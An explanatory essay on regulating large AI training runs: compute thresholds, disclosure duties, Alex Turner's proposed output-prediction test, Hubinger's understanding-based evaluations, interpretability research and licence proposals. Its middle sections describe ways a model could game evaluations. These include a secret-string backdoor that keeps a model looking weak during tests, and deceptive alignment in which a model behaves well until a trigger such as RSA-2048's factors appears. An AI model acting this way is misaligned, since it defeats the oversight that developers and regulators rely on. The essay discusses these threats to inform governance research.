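# Making permission to train large AI models depend on answers about their capabilities

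## Compute thresholds and questions about what a model can do

Developers train large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, by running a program that adjusts billions of numerical values until the model predicts its training data well. This can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Since 2023, lawmakers in several places have attached legal duties to the largest training runs. Most of these rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, and require their developers to tell a regulator or the public certain things about them. These have come to include the model's capabilities, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Some proposals would go further and let the developer train the model only after giving acceptable answers about its capabilities.

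Before a training run begins, a developer can calculate how much computation it will use, but the developer usually learns what the model can do by testing it after training.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single multiplications or additions. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

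For a language model, an estimate before the run needs two numbers from the training plan. One is the count of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the count of training tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. (In models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

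Take a planned model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but below 10^26, the figure in California's bills and in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The example is close to a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates from the model's parameter count and dataset size that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

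A second method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by how long they ran and the speed they actually reached. At rated speed, the example would take about 190,000 A100-weeks, or 16,000 chips for twelve weeks. Real runs take longer because chips in large clusters fall well short of their rated speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing the two methods' estimates as one way to verify a declared figure.

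Training compute is harder to determine without the developer's records. Companies increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes for the most capable systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Where details are missing, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores. On models whose true compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a 10^25 FLOP threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the inferred figure was 1.5 × 10^25.

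Researchers also disagree about which operations to count toward a model's training compute. After pretraining, the long run on general text, developers train the model further on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which is called post-training. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, since post-training usually added about 1% and, in the largest language-model case they knew of, about 14%. That advice is now dated. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor because OpenAI had turned to scaling up post-training. Erben and colleagues recommend counting, by default, everything that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, and listing the exceptions.

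### Why regulators count compute

Heim and Koessler give several reasons for preferring compute to other measures. It is a single number that a developer can calculate at little expense. The developer also knows it before training, because runs that use millions of dollars of chip time are planned in advance. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model or its data. Training cost also rises with compute. At 2024 rental prices, they estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most small firms.

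The external check is possible but so far little used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of verifying them.

None of the main defenders of compute thresholds treats compute as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of three correlations. More compute goes with lower loss, meaning fewer errors in predicting text. This is the most regular of the three, and researchers have fitted formulas to it called scaling laws. Lower loss goes with greater capability, though particular abilities can appear suddenly. Greater capability goes with greater risk, but the risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Because each correlation is imperfect,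 the overall correlation between compute and risk is weaker still. They conclude that compute should serve as an "initial filter", much as the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses a site only after finding that a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Pistillo and colleagues also want the threshold to trigger scrutiny, not to decide its outcome.

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional requirements, and that burdensome, final ones need a better measure. Refusing permission to train is about as burdensome as regulation can get. On their reasoning, a regulator could not justify a refusal by a count of operations alone and would also need evidence about capability. But they also exclude capability tests from the initial filter, because no one can run them early enough. A regulator that controls training would therefore need its best evidence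 about a model's capabilities when that evidence is hardest to obtain.

### Better algorithms, smaller models

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) rejects even the modest case for compute thresholds, arguing that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. Cleaner data and better training methods let small models outperform large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Hooker also argues that no government had explained why itCHOSE a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. She proposes a threshold that changes each year with the distribution of new models, and an index of risk that combines compute with other measures.

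The small-model examples are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare only parameters, while training compute depends on parameters times data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 trillion. The general point about efficiency still holds, and the policy writer Dean Ball put it in economic terms in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024). He argues that every developer already tries to use less compute because it costs money, and that a legal threshold adds another reason. Ball thinks regulators have two options, both bad. If they raise the threshold to keep pace with the largest models, smaller developers will soon match the models the old threshold covered while staying under the new one. If they leave it unchanged, it will come to cover much of the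 industry. Ball would still accept reporting requirements for the very largest training runs.

Defenders respond by giving the threshold a narrower purpose. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) claims only that new dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. A regulator could set the line between the current generation and the next, test everything above it, restrict models only on the basis of the results, and raise the line if the tests find nothing. This also partly answers Hooker's complaint that the numbers are arbitrary, since the line would only need to separate generations. Without a threshold, every new model would need testing, an expense that small firms could least afford. The argument is a good one for the first appearance of an ability, but it leaves open what happens two years later, when a cheaper model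 has the same ability, a question the article explicitly sets aside.

### Training in many places, and computing after training

Ball's second objection, in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), is that developers are learning to spread one training run over several data centres. If a law requires data centres to identify any customer who buys enough compute to train a covered model, a customer can divide the run among several sites and stay below the limit at each. The answer given in Transformer is that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it.

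The two sides are partly talking about different actors. Splitting a run does not change its total compute, so a developer that obeys the law still has to report 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP wherever the chips were. But splitting makes it harder to detect a developer that hides its training. Ball was not worried about the leading American companies either, and asked about "some other actor". Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists possible responses to such an actor, including a cap on memory in unmonitored clusters, a lower size limit for those clusters, and searches by internet providers for the data traffic that distributed training produces. Each response makes the regime more intrusive or can fail against a competent opponent.

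Even an honest count of training compute can understate a model's ability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that make a model more capable while adding little or nothing to the count, and proposes a correction for each.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: further training on selected data | Performance gain of about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count it when it exceeds 15% |
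| Reuse: training a new model with the help of an existing one | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Allow for a saving of up to 10 times |
| Expansion: enlarging a trained model instead of starting again | 20–76% less training compute | Allow for a saving of that size |
| More compute when the model is in use | 100 to 1,000 times more at use replaces about 100 times as much in training | Take compute at use into account |

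With a tenfold saving from reuse, the example model would need 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and would fall below a 10^25 threshold with the same abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings. A regulator could adopt the first three corrections, which are changes to how compute is counted. Compute at use is harder to handle. A "reasoning" model does better when it works longer on a question, so part of its ability depends on how much compute a user later devotes to it, which is unknown before training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, concluded that laws based on pretraining scale become less effective to the extent that progress comes from other sources. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the EU, British and former US thresholds covers compute at use, but still kept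 training compute as a useful first screen. Proposed repairs include adding a clause for models of similar ability, which a writer in Transformer concedes is "a bit of a fudge", and replacing compute with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text.

### How many models, and which way the line should move

When Hooker wrote in mid-2024, no deployed model had reached 10^26 FLOP. The first in Epoch AI's records was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out 22 more. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were about to pass the EU's threshold and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it.

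Forecasts agree that the number of models above fixed compute thresholds will rise. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. If a threshold instead covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. That is close to the 10 to 20 most advanced models that Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold is best suited to finding. But a relative threshold would reduce legal certainty, because a developer would have to know the size of its rivals' largest runs, which they keep secret.

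The compute needed for any given ability is falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold reduction each year. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, suggests that the reduction might be as high as sixtyfold. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. A 10^25 run would reach it in about two years at a threefold yearly reduction, one year at tenfold, and about seven months at sixtyfold.

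However, efficiency gains may depend on scale, with small runs benefiting less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the extrapolated gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the move to the transformer (the network design behind current language models) and a better balance between model size and data. If so, a small developer would not get the full gain. But Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23. Ho also credits much recent progress to better data, including text generated by stronger models, and better data does help small models.

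The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models therefore has to rise, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall, perhaps faster. No single number can do both, and much of the disagreement over thresholds is between people who want them for different purposes.

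### Four duties

A law can impose lighter or heavier duties on developers of models above the threshold. The lightest is a duty to notify an authority that a model exists or that a training run is planned. For the example model, this could be a letter stating 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and a start date. A duty to disclose goes further, because the developer must answer questions about the model, such as what its tests found or how it is protected from theft. A developer that reports alarming results has still complied with both duties, and any restriction has to come from a separate legal power.

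Release permission lets an authority keep a finished model from users. Evidence is strongest at this stage because evaluators can test the model itself. Training permission applies before a run starts or before it continues past a set point, when evidence is thin. The main reason for wanting control this early, according to Barnett, is that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and once it exists nobody can prove that every copy is gone. A release rule also doesn't cover theft of an unreleased model or its developer's internal use of it.

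Thresholds in force or recently in force have mostly triggered notification and disclosure. Limits on training itself appear mainly in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals relevant to international agreements, four of which name thresholds. Two of the four would ban training above 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP respectively, and both would prohibit the example model. The other two would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP but require a licence or monitoring from 10^25, so they would let the run go ahead under supervision.

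### The parts of a disclosure question

A disclosure question is a question about a model that its developer must answer to a regulator or the public. An example is "Could this model help a person with a biology degree make a dangerous virus?" The question alone is too vague to enforce, so a rule must also specify who chooses the question, when the developer must answer it, what counts as an answer, who checks the answer, and what happens if the developer does not know.

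A legislature, an agency, a panel of outside experts or the developer itself can choose the questions. A question written into a statute is hard to weaken but also hard to update when the technology changes. Developers know their models best, but they have an incentive to choose questions they can answer comfortably.

The evidence available about a model's capabilities depends on when the question is asked. Before training, the developer of the example model has a plan, the results of smaller models and any trend across them, so any answer is a forecast. Partway through, it can test a saved copy of the unfinished model. After training, it can test the finished model, although later fine-tuning or better tools may add abilities that the test missed.

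The rules need to specify the form of the answer as well as its subject. "Could this model help?" might call for a yes or no, a probability, a score on a named test, or a written argument with evidence. It is also easy to ask about the developer's conduct instead of the model, with a question such as "Did you test for this, and how?" A company can answer that truthfully and completely without revealing whether the model is dangerous. Even a direct question about the model needs a standard for how hard testers must try to elicit a capability, because a model that refuses to discuss viruses in ordinary use may still have the knowledge.

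An inspector can check a declared compute figure against chip records. Checking a claim about capability requires access to the model and people who know how to test it, in this case virologists as well as programmers. The checker may be a government institute or an auditor paid by the developer. Under some rules nobody checks, and the developer faces a penalty if a false statement comes to light later.

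In Hyperdimensional, Ball discussed a proposed US rule that would have required cloud companies to watch for customers training models with dangerous potential. Ball asked how a cloud company could know a model's potential capabilities before its training, and whether even the developer would know. Before training, "we do not know" will often be the honest answer to a question as specific as the one about the virus. A rule can accept that answer and file it, or require the developer to find out by testing smaller models first or pausing at intervals during the run. It can also assume the model will be dangerous and require the corresponding safeguards, or refuse permission until the developer does know. Filing the answer amounts to little more than notification, while refusing permission comes close to a ban on large runs.

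## Alex Turner's 2023 test: predict the model's outputs or stop

A regulator that refuses permission until a developer understands its model needs a way to test that understanding. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed one in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023). Officials would give the developer pieces of text, and the developer would have to predict how its model would continue them. If the predictions were too far off, the developer could not release the model and perhaps could not continue training it. Turner wrote at the time that the idea was not ready to implement, and he later withdrew his support for it. But few proposals have specified so exactly what a developer must know and how an official would check it.

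### How the test would work

A language model does not produce a word directly. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them, and a separate step picks one. Turner's example of a prompt is "In the year 2042, humans finally". The developer might answer that the likeliest next token is "unlocked", with a probability of 0.04, then "achieved", with 0.015, and so on down the list. The test would go like this:

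1. The government supplies some hundreds of varied prompts, with new ones for every attempt.
2. The developer writes down its predicted probabilities for the token after each prompt, without running the model. Officials might grade only the likeliest few tokens.
3. The developer may get help from other AI systems, but only from systems whose outputs it can itself predict to the same standard.
4. Officials compare the predictions with the model's real probabilities and average the errors over all the prompts. The average must stay under a fixed tolerance.

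The rule about helpers is meant to prevent the obvious shortcut of training a near-copy of the model and using its answers.

The test requires an existing model, so it cannot decide whether a developer may start its first training run. Turner suggested that developers might have to pass it at regular checkpoints before continuing to train, alongside licences, compute caps and other tests. In the discussion under the post, Turner also described allowing developers to train larger models only after they had predicted the outputs of the previous ones. Developers would therefore have to pass the test to continue training past each checkpoint, to release a finished model, and to start training a larger one.

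Checking these predictions is much easier for the official than checking a claim about viruses, because comparing two lists of numbers requires no expertise in virology. A developer that doesn't know how its model will behave also can't hide this with a well-written report, because its predictions will be inaccurate.

### Scoring a prediction

The post sets no formula for the error. One natural choice is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If p is the model's real probability for a token and q is the developer's prediction, then:

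error = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Take a prompt after which only three tokens are possible:

| Token | Real probability | Predicted | p × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.109 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.040 |

The error is about 0.04 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a developer who had no idea and gave each token a probability of one third would score 0.20. The formula penalizes overconfidence heavily. A prediction of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01 is off by at most 0.09 on any token, but it scores 0.15 because it gives almost no probability to token C, which the model produces a tenth of the time. A different formula would give different numbers. For example, averaging the absolute differences between the logarithms turns the 0.04 in the table into 0.29, so a tolerance is meaningful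 only once the formula is fixed.

Turner suggested giving more weight to important prompts, such as those that try to turn the model into an agent that pursues a goal by itself. Suppose the developer's prediction error is 0.04 on 199 of 200 prompts and 3 on the last, an agent prompt. An error of 3 is roughly what a developer gets by giving a 5% chance to a token that the model is certain to produce. The plain average is 0.055, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the developer would pass despite being badly wrong about the most important prompt. If that prompt counts twenty times, the average rises to 0.31 and the developer fails.

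Predicting a model's outputs is easy to confuse with predicting text, which is what the model itself does. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* compares people and models at guessing the next word of a passage, and people do worse. Turner thought predicting the probabilities a model will assign is probably far harder still.

### What a pass would show

Turner argues that nobody could predict a model's outputs this precisely without understanding the model. The test would also discourage developers from making models harder to predict, since they would then have more trouble getting approval. A company that asked for quick approval because it had only slightly modified an older model could show this by predicting the new model's outputs. Regulators would not need a theory of which abilities are dangerous, or have to guess how long safety research will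 take. Turner at first preferred the test to a 30-year cap on compute partly because the test would determine when large training runs could resume, whereas the number 30 was arbitrary.

Passing the test would not show that a model is safe. A commenter pointed out that the proposal, read literally, would let a developer deploy a model after correctly predicting that the model would cause harm. Turner agreed that the test covers only predictability. For example, a developer would pass if it predicted, token by token, a 400-billion-parameter model's explanation of how to make a dangerous virus. A regulator would still have to ask separately what the model can do.

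### A standard that almost nothing meets

Turner doubted that anyone could pass the test without serious effort and a solution to superposition, even for solu-2l, a research model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping the concepts, which makes its internal values hard to interpret. The 400-billion-parameter model is about 63,000 times as large as solu-2l.

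Several commenters concluded that the proposal was effectively a ban. One asked whether a developer could pass the test for an obviously safe model, such as a newly fine-tuned version of a small Llama model. Another argued that it would outlaw software for reading handwritten digits, since nobody can say in advance whether such a program will mistake a badly drawn 9 for an 8. Turner also worried that the test might be too strict, and gave this as a reason for not lobbying for it as it stood. The tolerance could start loose and tighten over the years. A milder test might require predicting only which algorithm the model would write for a coding task, though Turner thought that far too easy. In the post, Turner answered "Good" to the complaint that nobody would be able to train new frontier models for a long time.

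A compute threshold would exempt the digit reader, and the proposal was always aimed at powerful models. But officials would still have no grounds for letting through a large model that is harmless but unpredictable, because the test doesn't measure danger.

Turner also expected readers to ask why anyone would want a model whose answers they could work out by hand. He answered that the developer would painstakingly but roughly predict a few hundred outputs to get permission to produce millions.

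### Models trained to look predictable

Commenters also proposed ways to pass without understanding anything. Turner's answers to them were uneven:

- Train the model to be very stupid unless the prompt begins with a secret string that the government doesn't know. The commenter compared this to Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. Turner was concerned about this one and offered no fix.
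- Push the model towards simple statistics about which word follows which, then use a table of those statistics to predict it just well enough. Turner expected this to damage the model's performance too much to be worthwhile.
- Train the model to imitate one person blurting out whatever comes to mind. Turner answered that the developer must predict the probabilities of several tokens, and naming the likeliest one would not be enough.
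- Break the model into single arithmetic steps, each simple enough to count as a predictable helper, and let the helpers do the sum. This amounts to running the model by another route. Turner was not worried by it, but conceded elsewhere in the discussion that understanding the parts does not mean understanding the whole, and that developers should have to predict any combination of helpers as well.

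The secret string is the most damaging of these because it needs no new technique and doesn't reduce the model's performance. It requires deliberate fraud, which a regulator could punish if someone found out, as governments punished Volkswagen. One commenter thought developers who knowingly deployed a harmful model were much less likely than an accident to cause a total catastrophe, but still saw them as a risk.

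### Situations that no tester can create

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thought the test could fail even with an honest developer because of deceptive alignment, in which a model has some goal of its own and behaves well during training and testing in order to get through them. In a comment under the post, he imagined an extremely capable model of this kind that was trained to predict web text. A developer could predict its answers to ordinary prompts by assuming that it is a near-perfect predictor of web text and building the best statistical description of web text that the rules allow. The developer would learn nothing about this particular model by doing so. The predictions would hold until the model had a real opportunity to act against its developers, and then they would fail without warning.

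Officials could try to include such an opportunity among the prompts, but a cautious model might wait for evidence they cannot fake. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Hubinger cites the researcher Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but testers can't write the prompt unless they can factor the number.

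Turner did not believe that training would produce a model with such a trigger. Turner thought that word statistics could reduce a developer's prediction error only to a certain level, and that going below it would require modelling how the network actually works. The exact probabilities also carry information about the network's internals, though Turner was very unsure how much. Many different algorithms might fit the same 200 predictions within the tolerance. To make the test harder to pass with statistics alone, Turner suggested asking developers to predict what the model does after someone alters its internals, for instance by switching off certain components.

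Hubinger replied that a regulator cannot certify a model as safe based on a guess about what training is likely to produce. Hubinger was right about that, and Turner soon accepted it. But the argument shows only that passing the test does not prove a model is safe. A developer that fails has still shown that it does not know how its model behaves on ordinary text, and it presumably knows even less about how the model behaves in unusual situations.

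### Two retreats

Turner originally presented the test as a sufficient condition for deploying powerful language models. He withdrew that claim within days, in an edit of 26 June 2023, after the exchange with Hubinger. He wrote instead that governments should probably ban powerful models indefinitely, and that they should consider the prediction test as one tool among several.

On 26 March 2024 Turner stopped endorsing the post, for an unrelated reason. Turner no longer believed that pretraining produces deceptively aligned models, so pretraining very large ones no longer seemed inherently dangerous, which removed Turner's reason for the test. Neither retreat came from new evidence about whether prediction shows understanding, and the second will not persuade anyone who still takes deceptive alignment seriously, as Hubinger did.

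### Testing the developer's understanding

Three months before Turner's post, Hubinger proposed an alternative in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). It depends on a distinction between what a model could do if it tried and what it would try to do. Hubinger thinks testers can measure the first fairly reliably by training the model on the task. Training corrects a model that fails on purpose, unless the model can interfere with the training process, which Hubinger expects to be difficult for a long time. Pretending to have good intentions is much easier, because training rewards good behaviour whatever the model's reasons for it. On this view, a regulator can rely on behavioural tests to find out whether a model could help someone make a virus, but it needs evidence that developers understand their models once those models are so capable that safety depends on what they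 would choose to do.

Hubinger therefore wants an evaluation of whether the developer can explain what sort of model it got and why training produced that one. He thinks the standard should not prescribe a method, because methods change, but should be strict enough to catch dangerous failures and become stricter as models become more capable. Hubinger considered several existing techniques and found none adequate. In causal scrubbing, researchers test an explanation of a network by scrambling the parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation and checking that the network's behaviour stays the same. But the explanation "every part matters" passes automatically. Redwood Research, which was working on the method, replied that it was experimenting with a penalty for larger explanations. Auditing games measure how well researchers can tell different models apart, which tests the researchers'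 tools but gives little evidence of how well anyone understands a particular model. Hubinger found prediction inadequate for the reasons he later gave Turner.

In follow-up comments, Hubinger suggested some ideas closer to a usable test. A developer could show that it can remove a bad behaviour just by deleting training data. This would prove that it knows which data taught the model which behaviour, but it would require retraining the model, which is enormously expensive. Or regulators could require an exact explanation of every failure, on the theory that a developer able to explain all past failures might be able to prevent the worst future ones. Hubinger also wanted any such test to give guarantees about the worst case, which Turner's tolerance doesn't do because it is an average.

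Hubinger gave a simplified illustration of how this might fit into a rule about training. The developer may train the next model if the trend in capability tests shows that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. If it might be able to, the developer needs good evidence that it would not try, and without that evidence must not train anything larger. This second step needs a test that did not exist. Hubinger's article names the key assumption behind each of the other kinds of evaluation, but the entry for understanding-based evaluation is "???". Hubinger's proposal had a better target than Turner's test, which might measure the wrong thing, but it lacked a definite procedure like Turner's.

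### Predicting behaviour from the inside, 2025 and 2026

Since then researchers have tested, on very small networks, whether someone who predicts a model well must understand it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules fitted the training examples equally well. The first required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second also required proper nesting. The string "(())" satisfies both rules, "(()" satisfies neither, and "))((" satisfies only the first. The networks never saw strings like "))((" in training, so the researchers could use them afterwards to find out which rule each network had learned. They could usually predict this from which brackets the network gave weight to when it processed familiar strings.

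Li and colleagues switched off these internal patterns to see whether they caused the behaviour. Some of the patterns that predicted the nesting rule turned out to work against it. The forecast was right even though the obvious explanation for it was wrong, which weakens Turner's inference from prediction to understanding. The study also found a small-scale version of Hubinger's worry, with no deception involved. A few networks that were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings judged unfamiliar ones only by whether the first bracket was an opening one, and their ordinary performance did not reveal this. Internal patterns may still be useful for forecasting without a causal explanation, but Li and colleagues could check theirs against hundreds of networks whose behaviour they knew, while the developer of a frontier model has very few comparable models to check against.

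The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, sets a stricter standard. It wants to deduce a network's accuracy from its parameters alone, at least as precisely as running the network on samples would with the same amount of computation. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters and correctly finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of its sixteen neurons do, but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy well. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton still described such models as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

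ARC's standard differs from Turner's because it covers all inputs at once. A person can work out by hand what a 432-parameter network will answer to one particular input, though Turner's rules would count that as running the network. Still, solu-2l is nearly 15,000 times larger than the network ARC failed on, so Turner's doubt about solu-2l looks well founded.

If this kind of deduction worked on large models, it would answer Hubinger's objection better than any set of prompts. Suppose a dangerous output needs three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who only runs the model will need about 10^18 samples to see it. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately, using about 3 million samples in total. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) does something similar on real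 but simple networks. Its method follows an approximate probability distribution through the layers to estimate the average output without running the network, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needs. Using as much computation as a million samples would take, it can sometimes estimate the chance of a one-in-a-hundred-million output to within 30%.

However, those networks were untrained, with random parameters. Training creates the kind of structure that the method ignores, and ARC expects that extending it to trained networks will be much harder. A method for real models would also have to handle the inputs that users send, and ARC lists this among the parts still missing.

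Current methods are far from passing this test on a frontier model. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that nobody can predict by analysing GPT-5.6 how often it will solve maths problems drawn from a simple distribution, and that the only way to find out is to run it. This success rate is a single number, while Turner's test requires a whole list of probabilities after every prompt. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

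Less complete methods have had more success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers detected a model's hidden deceptive behaviour from its internal activity, although ordinary tests could miss it. That gives a regulator some hope of detecting hidden behaviour triggered by secret strings. But the most detailed methods need too many resources to use on frontier models, and many of them study a simpler stand-in network that may produce the same outputs by a different process. Explanations that looked rigorous have also needed replacing. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn a certain algebraic task, but they found that explanation incomplete in 2024 and its replacement incomplete in 2025.

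Barez and colleagues conclude that this work cannot guarantee safety by itself, and ask researchers to say how much of a model they examined and with which tools. A developer could then report that it found no mechanism for deception in the part it searched, without claiming that the model has none. A regulator could require this disclosure today, but would have no pass mark for granting or refusing permission.

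## Proposals for a licence to train

Turner's test needs a model that already exists. Several groups have designed licences that a developer would need before starting a training run, when an applicant can offer only plans and forecasts. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong proposed rules for large runs, with inspectors and an expert board. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a four-tier scheme the same year. The Center for AI Policy announced a complete model bill for the United States in a *Release* of April 2024. ControlAI, a campaign group, included licensing in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. None of these designs has become law. All four would control training, and the last three would also control release.

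### What triggers the licence

The LessWrong rules set two compute thresholds. A training run above the lower one may proceed only under inspection, and a run above the upper one is forbidden unless the developer gets special permission. Developers would have to count all the computation behind a model since September 2021, including any older model they built on and any model that wrote training data for them. This would prevent them from avoiding the thresholds by reusing an existing model. The thresholds would rise slightly every day, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ends. An international board of experts could vote to lower them quickly after a discovery that made training more efficient.

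The Future of Life Institute proposes requiring approval before training runs that use at least 10^26 FLOP, with a stricter tier from 10^27. Each tier also has a capability trigger. For example, a model of any size belongs in the 10^26 tier if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Since nobody can confirm this before training, whether a run needed approval would usually depend on its compute. The capability trigger would mostly apply to smaller models after training, when only their release could still be controlled.

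ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for lawmakers, sets the threshold for a training licence at 10^25 FLOP. Data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a separate licence, and so would companies building applications on a licensed model.

According to *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading by the blogger Zvi, the Center for AI Policy's bill would require developers training a model above 10^24 FLOP to register their training plans and test it every month. They would have to stop if the model scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks. A "high-concern" system would need four permits, for the hardware, the training run, possession of the trained model and its deployment. A system is of high concern if it has a capability that could pose major security risks, or if it is at or very near the frontier of AI development, because the threats there "are not yet fully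 understood".

The earlier example model, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would therefore need a training licence from ControlAI's regulator. It would probably need only registration under the Future of Life Institute's tiers. It would need a permit under the model bill if it was close to the frontier at the time, as models of that size were in 2024.

### What the applicant must answer

Three of the designs require developers to say little about capabilities before training. For runs between the two LessWrong thresholds, the developer answers no questions in advance, but inspectors use a fixed share of the run's compute budget to test for dangerous capabilities at several points during training. Above the upper threshold, the developer has to argue only that its safety mechanisms are adequate. The Future of Life Institute's proposal requires a "safety plan", but its table of tiers does not list what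 the plan must contain. ControlAI wants a detailed plan for reducing risks that is in line with the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and includes procedures for shutting down a system that turns out to be too dangerous.

The model bill is far more specific. Zvi's account of its criteria for a training permit can be put as eight questions:

1. What are the greatest capabilities you intend the system to have?
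2. Why is it safe to build a system with those capabilities?
3. What theory predicts how its capabilities will develop?
4. How will you detect departures from the prediction, and what will you do about them, up to halting the run and telling the government?
5. What are the maximum compute, the time frame and the schedule?
6. How will you keep the model from escaping during training?
7. Who in the company and the government will learn what, and when, as training proceeds?
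8. How will you detect attempts at unauthorised access?

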